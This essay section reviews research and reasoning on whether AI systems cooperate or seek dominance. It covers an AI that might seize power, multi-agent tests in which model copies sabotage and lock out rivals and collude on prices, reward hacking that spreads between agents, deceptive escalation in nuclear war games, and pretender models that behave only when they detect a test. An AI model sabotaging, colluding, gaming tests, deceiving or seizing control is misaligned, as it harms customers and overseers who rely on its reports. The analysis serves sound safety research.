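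ECL could favour integration more directly if many distant cooperators shared the goals of people on Earth. Suppose the AI designing the catalyst believes that as many of them share the company's goals as share its own, and so gives the company's payoffs the same weight as its own. If the company delivers the ship, the combined payoff is 6 if the AI delivers the design and 5 if it cheats. If the company cheats, the combined payoffs are 5 and 2. The AI therefore delivers even in a single round. Oesterheld works through a similar case and adds that in repeated dealings the AI might still punish a cheat, since a partner that could cheat freely would keep doing so.

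The same AI might still seize power if it thought it could serve everyone's goals better by running the world itself. It would have a reason not to if distant cooperators also cared about how it gained control, or if it believed many of them valued letting weaker beings govern themselves.

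## Do present AI systems cooperate or seek dominance?

Besides theorizing about what a rational AI would do, researchers can observe what existing AI systems do when they have a chance to exploit others. Most of their experiments use large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. The models play games for points, work in teams or act as national leaders in invented crises.

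### Cooperation in repeated games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, including auctions, bargaining and tests of trust, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation. These included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several public goods games, in which each player gains by contributing less to a shared pot but everyone does better if all contribute. The standard prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the catalyst example. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters such as J and F so that the names of the options would not influence the models.

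The models were about equally skilled at competing and coordinating, but they differed in how often they cooperated, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Such different behavior at similar skill levels fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although the thesis concerns final goals rather than habits in a game.

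The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Much of this predictive power came from Anthropic's four larger models, which all had rates between 69% and 71.5%. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's, so it is hard to predict how a model will behave just from knowing that OpenAI or Google made it.

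The study's design partly explains the gap between the extremes. Nine of the more capable models played only against simple programs such as tit for tat, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. The other 16 models, most of them smaller, also played one another, with five trials per combination. Among the nine, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% and the Claude models about 70%. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the 48-fold gap between the extremes.

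Cooperation also changed a great deal from one generation to the next. In OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 and 6.3% with GPT-5. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% with Gemini 3. Affonso found that neither improvements in ability nor developers' announced changes would have predicted these shifts. A company that uses a model to negotiate could therefore find that the next version cooperates much more or much less.

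### The last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so cooperating in the last round could not benefit them in later ones. People cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. The table compares three models across the cooperation games.

| Model | All rounds | Last round | After partner cooperated | After partner cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
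| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. The careful Fool would play this way, keeping his word until betrayal is safe. An average cooperation rate can hide this strategy, because a model that always cooperated in the first nine rounds and always cheated in the tenth would still score 90%.

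Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they simply don't reason backwards from the last round. A simpler description also fits the numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 usually copied its partner's previous move. If 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, a player with its habits would cooperate in round ten with a probability of

0.59 × 0.928 + 0.41 × 0.045 ≈ 0.57.

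The model may therefore have played the last round like any other. That would make it a reliable partner in this game, but it doesn't show that the model would still cooperate if it could gain much more by cheating. Gemini's cheating in the last round is weak evidence too. Textbooks give cheating as the correct answer, so a model that was only trying to play well would also choose it.

All three models were unforgiving. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave fewer than one in twenty betrayals, compared with a quarter for the generous version of tit for tat. Oddly, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner cheated (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%).

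### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of the same model that received incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own.

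Some of these contests ended when one agent locked the others out of the machine. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when the agents agreed to a truce, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. Anthropic ran 120 contests with each model. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most contests with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. Some Mythos agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out and then let them back in.

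Unlike Hobbes's bees, these copies had different goals and became rivals. Much of the fighting came from distrust, and truces became possible when the agents realised the others were also following orders. An agent didn't need any ambition to rule to lock out a rival. This small act of dominance helped it finish its job, much as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and likewise found reckless pursuit of a task, which is dangerous but not a bid for lasting power.

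AIs can also cooperate at other people's expense, including that of customers. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Similarity did not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment, which cut everyone's reward. Evidential reasoning would have favoured cooperation, since each agent could expect its near-copies to choose as it did.

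Gauthier's constrained maximiser also needs to recognise cheats, and models differ in how well they do this. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

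### How cheating becomes a group norm

If an AI chooses integration, it matters how the group around it comes to treat an action as permitted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent wrote a program that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. The agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the fault. Its instructions forbade code that merely tricked the test.

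Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The written rule was the same in both cases. Vaid compares this to how people copy what they see others do, especially when someone in authority seems to approve.

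The file also showed the agents how to cheat, which could explain the result without any norm. To separate the two explanations, Vaid kept the cheat and changed its label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore increased copying, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

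Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. In teams with one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning was much less effective when the system had labeled the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent that always cheated was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

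The effect on later work varied by setting. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The agents seem to have picked up a context-dependent habit rather than a lasting goal.

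Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With only 84 cases, its true cheating rate could still be up to about 3.5%, or nine agents in a network of 256. Vaid adds that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Something similar happened without a researcher planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a way to trick the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that copies of a model may go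 wrong together in "sudden turns", and recommends that developers monitor them with a different model, ideally from another family.

These results complicate the case for integration, because an AI that readily adopts the norms around it will be a good partner in an honest group but a bad one in a corrupt group. Its conduct could change without any change in its training.

### Simulated nuclear crises

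Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models in a setting much closer to war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. All three models now have successors.

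Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games, and the level of a threat against cities in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Nuclear moves seldom worked as deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

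The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action at or above a limited strike, and his scale places threats against cities higher than that. He would therefore count a model that threatened cities without firing anything.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one of those games and a final warning in the other. The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's own behaviour. Payne explains the accidents in his text, but the totals alone would mislead readers.

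#### Deadlines and deception

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually by showing restraint while they escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in all eight. In one of these, it seemed restrained for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign near the deadline. Its opponent had noted the earlier restraint and predicted a conventional attack.

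This resembles Gemini's behaviour in Affonso's last round, but the cause is less clear because Payne's deadline scenarios were also more frightening, as he acknowledges. In one, the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the danger as well as to the time limit.

Claude Sonnet 4 was honest mainly at low levels of conflict, where its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at the highest levels, 60% were. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it. Claude's honesty at low levels made its later deception more effective, whether or not Claude planned it that way.

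#### Did the game demand escalation?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded aggression. The state that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The prompts also warned against compromise. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, whoever struck first would probably survive, which is Hobbes's argument for anticipation. A model that refused to make concessions was partly responding to these rules and prompts.

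However, the instructions did not make nuclear war inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games show how language models behave, not how human leaders would. They find the escalation unsurprising given the texts models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Few texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war.

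This is a good reason not to use the results to predict human crises. It is less reassuring about AI, because a model that escalates out of habit can do as much damage as one that escalates in order to win. The difference still affects what the results imply about long-run strategy, because a habit learned from books about nuclear war might not appear in trade or ordinary politics, whereas a general tendency to seek dominance would.

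#### AI as a national strategist

Governments might one day rely on AI models to plan their strategy against rivals that do the same. RAND researcher Mazarr (2026) explores this possibility in the chapter *AI as Strategist*. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini various scenarios, let them react to one another's moves and then had them discuss the lessons.

Mazarr expects AI strategists to make dozens of moves a day as they probe for an advantage. His exercises suggested that models can be aware of the risk of escalation and still get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He worries most that people would lose control. Leaders might be afraid to intervene because their rival's AI would gain while they deliberated, and people already tend to hand tiring decisions to AI models.

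Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, since he tried only a few models and scenarios. His argument about speed does not require the models to seek power. Two governments could each order an AI to defend its country, and both AIs could obey while the crisis got worse. The bargaining failures that lead to war would be harder to repair, because leaders would have less time to exchange information or work out a deal.

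### Would models defer to cosmic norms?

In March 2026, a researcher ran an exploratory experiment on how models weigh human interests against those of a cosmic host. The researcher wrote 30 scenarios with the help of language models, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, a model chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

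Claude models did most of the drafting of constitutions for a future superintelligence, in a process that drew on ECL, the theory of cooperation between distant agents. One constitution put the probability that a cosmic host exists at 10%, and another put it at 90%. The researcher compared each model's choices with and without these constitutions in its instructions.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro followed cosmic norms in 18% of its answers, compared with 3% to 7% for the two Claude Opus models and 0% to 11% for the two GPT models. Claude generally favoured human welfare, and GPT favoured reducing suffering. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35%, and the 10% version lowered it by 15 percentage points. Even with the 90% version, Gemini ranked the cosmic option last in 53% of its answers.

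Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, with its cosmic choices rising by only 3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but nearly all of that shift was toward reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 became less willing to follow cosmic norms. The constitutions help explain such results because they prioritized preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, cosmic cooperation required letting trillions of simulated beings suffer, and several models that had chosen cooperation without a constitution rejected it after reading the 90% version.

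Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and instructed models to reason as if they were choosing a policy for many similar agents. With it, Gemini chose the cosmic option 25 points more often, a larger increase than with the 90% version. Gemini may have been responding to the decision theory rather than the talk of aliens. But this constitution also left out the priority on suffering, and that omission may have made Gemini more likely to choose the cosmic option.

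The samples are small. Most models answered each scenario three times, and some only once. With 90 answers, a change of 3 percentage points is about three answers. Gemini's rise of 17 points is about 15 answers, but repeated answers to the same scenario tend to agree, so the rise could come from only five or six scenarios.

The experiment mainly measured how readily a model adopts the values in a document. A model that follows cosmic norms because its instructions favour them is deferring to whoever wrote the instructions. Gemini's flexibility could help developers who want an AI to respect older powers, but someone else could use it to give the AI different values. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by only 12 points under the 90% constitution, so this trait may be no more stable than cooperation was in Affonso's games.

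### Would they behave the same outside a test?

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the goal, such as earning points, maximising profit or defending a country. The results are therefore better evidence of how models pursue a given goal than of which goals they would pursue without instructions. For example, a model that raises prices when told to maximise profit has not shown that it would seek wealth otherwise.

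The stakes were also unlike those of a real bid for dominance. In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, a model wins or loses only a few points, which it can't spend and which give it no power over anyone. These games don't measure any of the values in the threshold formula. The sabotage among Anthropic's coding agents is somewhat closer to the real case, because the agents controlled actual machines and one could stop the others from acting.

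A model may also suspect that it is in a test. This could make a model with hidden aims look better than it is. It could also make a model look worse, since one that takes a nuclear crisis for fiction may escalate when it would not if it believed people would die.

A clean test record is much weaker evidence of honesty if a dishonest model would be good at spotting tests. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be honest or to be a pretender that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If a pretender fails to recognise 1% of tests, and cheats in those, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. After 300 clean results, the developers should lower their estimate that the model is a pretender from 50% to about 5%. If a pretender fails to recognise only 0.1% of tests, it has a 74% chance of passing all 300, and the estimate should fall only to about 43%.

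Testing models under varied conditions can reveal unsafe behavior that more trials of the same kind might miss. Payne recommends testing with and without deadlines, because GPT-5.2 looked peaceful in open-ended games but not when a deadline was near. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work, because a model that seldom cheated when working alone did so nearly every time after it saw a cheat accepted.
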